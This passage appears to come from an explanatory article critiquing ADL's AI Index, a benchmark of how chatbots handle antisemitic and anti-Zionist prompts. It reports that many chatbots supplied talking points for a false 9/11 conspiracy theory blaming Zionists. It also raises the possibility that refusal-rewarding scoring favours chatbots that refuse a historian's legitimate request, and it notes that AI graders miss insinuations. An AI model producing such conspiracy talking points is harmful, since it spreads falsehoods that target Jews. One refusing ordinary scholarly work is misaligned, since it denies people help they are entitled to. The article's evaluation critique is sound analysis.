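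An answer could lose points for failing to challenge a claim, so these scores are not rates of offensive output, and Grok's 21 does not mean that 79% of its answers were antisemitic. Few average users ask for talking points in favour of Holocaust denial, although ADL says that it imitated average users rather than bad actors. Refusals score well on such requests, so a chatbot with a high score might also refuse a historian who needs a plain summary of the same article. Testing for this would require paired requests, as in HateCheck. The AI graders are another source of error, since they may overlook the same insinuations as the chatbots they grade.

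The anti-Zionist category is the most disputed part of the design. ADL regards the vilification of Zionism, the movement to establish and protect a Jewish state in Israel, as a form of antisemitism. According to Lawfare, its head, Jonathan Greenblatt, said in 2022 that "anti-Zionism is antisemitism". After the attacks of 7 October 2023, ADL began to include rallies with anti-Zionist slogans in its annual count of antisemitic incidents. Crary (2026), in *Campus antisemitism really was that bad, and it peaked in 2024*, reports that 45% of the incidents ADL counted in 2025 related to Israel or Zionism. Some critics, including some Jews, consider ADL's criteria too broad. ADL replies that it takes care not to conflate general criticism of Israel with antisemitism. Aryeh Tuchman, who used to lead the ADL centre that produces the count, attributes ADL's approach to a genuine concern for the safety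 of American Jews, but says many people would disagree with the approach.

That argument is about the count of incidents, but it also affects the AI Index. Someone who considers a statement legitimate criticism of Zionism will think a chatbot was right not to call it antisemitic, while ADL's graders may deduct points. Not every item in the category is disputed. In one test, the chatbots were given a magazine cover that blamed Zionists for the attacks of 11 September 2001, a false conspiracy theory under either definition, and many supplied talking points to support it. Readers who reject ADL's definition can still use the results for anti-Jewish bias, which includes claims such as that Jews control the media. The chatbots generally rebutted those claims better than the anti-Zionist material.
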